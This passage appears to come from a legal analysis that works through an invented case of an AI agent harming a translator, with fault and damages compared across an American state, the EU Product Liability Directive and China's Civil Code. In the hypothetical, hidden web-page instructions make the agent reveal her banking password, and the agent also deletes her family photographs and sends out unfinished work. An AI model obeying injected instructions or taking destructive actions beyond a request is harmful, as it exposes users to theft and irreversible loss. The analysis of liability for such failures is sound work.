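Consider an invented case. A freelance translator installs an agent through a cloud host's one-click service. The host sells the agent under its own brand, using a framework from one company and a model from another. The installation screen warns that the agent may misread instructions and that users should keep bank passwords and irreplaceable files away from it. She ignores the warning, and three things go wrong:

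- Hidden instructions on a web page make the agent reveal her banking password. A thief takes 40,000, which her bank refuses to refund.
- She asks the agent to free up some space, and it deletes her family photographs. Restoring them costs 5,000.
- The agent sends an unfinished translation to a client's customers, and the client loses business worth 20,000.

The total is 65,000 in the local currency. The thief disappears.

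In this example, which uses invented percentages, the court finds the translator 20% at fault, the host 40% because its default settings gave the agent access to everything, the framework company 25% because it built no approval step, and the model developer 15% because it knew that its model followed hidden instructions. If the court could divide the whole loss this way, the translator would bear 13,000, the host 26,000, the framework company 16,250 and the model developer 9,750.

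In practice each legal system excludes part of the loss. The client is likely to sue the translator for breach of contract wherever they live, so the calculations below assume that she owes the client the full 20,000 and cannot pass it on.

**An American state with several liability and a 51% bar.** The translator's failure-to-warn claim is weak because she ignored the warning she received. She would do better to argue that the agent should have asked before deleting anything. The economic loss rule would probably defeat her claim for the stolen money, leaving only her claim for the photographs. If the court treats them as property, the host pays 2,000, the framework company 1,250 and the model developer 750. She bears the remaining 1,000, and might bear more if the terms of service exclude the host's liability for its share. In a state with contributory negligence, she would recover nothing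 for negligence.

**A European Union country applying the Product Liability Directive.** The directive covers the photographs, as long as she never used them for work, but not the stolen money or the client's lost business. The three companies are jointly and severally liable, so she can demand the whole sum from the host. If the court reduces her award by 20% because she ignored the warning, the host must pay her 4,000, and it can then try to recover 2,000 of that from the other two companies. The court might not reduce the award, since a manufacturer should expect some customers to click past a warning. For the stolen money, she would have to rely on her contract with the host or on national law.

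**China.** Fault liability would probably apply, with each company paying its proportionate share under Article 1172 of the Civil Code. Article 1173 lets the court reduce the award because the injured person was also at fault. A Chinese court could treat both the stolen money and the photographs as losses of her property, totaling 45,000. After the reduction for her fault, and on the invented shares, the host would pay 18,000, the framework company 11,250 and the model developer 6,750. If the court could not determine the companies' shares, each would pay 12,000.

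| | American state with several liability | EU directive | Chinese Civil Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator bears | 61,000 | 61,000 | 29,000 |
| Cloud host pays in the end | 2,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Framework company pays in the end | 1,250 | 1,250 | 11,250 |
| Model developer pays in the end | 750 | 750 | 6,750 |
| Most she can demand from the host alone | 2,000 | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| What she collects if the framework company is bankrupt | 2,750 | 4,000 | 24,750 |

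The American and European results are the same in the first four rows, although only one system requires proof of carelessness. In both, the companies pay about 6% of the total because the law excludes the larger losses before anyone divides them. Joint liability protects her if a company goes bankrupt, but only for the photographs.

The Chinese result looks generous because it assumes she can prove all three companies were at fault. The host would point to the warning on its installation screen, and the model developer might rely on a general notice that its model makes mistakes. The court could also assign much of the stolen 40,000 to the thief, whose share she would never collect. An American jury could do the same in a state that lets it assign fault to people outside the lawsuit, if her claim for the stolen money survived.

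The translator's share of the fault may also be higher than 20%. The mock jurors assigned an average of 41% to the shop owner who had ignored two emails. If the translator's share were 41%, the three companies would owe her only 2,950 for the photographs in the American state, and if it were above 50%, they would owe her nothing.

### If the host had seen an official alert

In a second version of the example, the only change is that the host's staff had read an official alert before the host sold the agent. The alert resembled the one that China's national computer emergency team issued on 10 March 2026, which covered both hidden instructions and misunderstood commands. The host left its settings as they were. Its share rises to 55%, while the translator's falls to 15%, the framework company's to 20% and the model developer's to 10%. These figures are invented too.

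In the American state, the host's payment for the photographs rises only from 2,000 to 2,750. The change matters more in a state that holds a defendant with most of the fault jointly liable, because the translator could now collect the companies' entire 4,250 from the host. In China, the host's payment rises from 18,000 to 24,750. Under the European directive, the companies were liable whether or not they knew of the danger, so the alert mainly affects how they divide the payment among themselves.

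The alert could have its greatest effect on the host's contract. A company that left its settings unchanged, knowing they exposed customers to theft, may have been grossly negligent, and gross negligence can defeat a contractual waiver in both California and China. If the waiver failed, the translator might have a contract claim for the stolen 40,000, a loss that neither American product liability law nor the European directive would normally cover.

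If the host had seen only the Chinese industry ministry's alert of February 2026, the translator would gain little, because none of her losses began with an open connection. If an alert was public, the host could also argue that she should have seen it too and should bear more of the fault.
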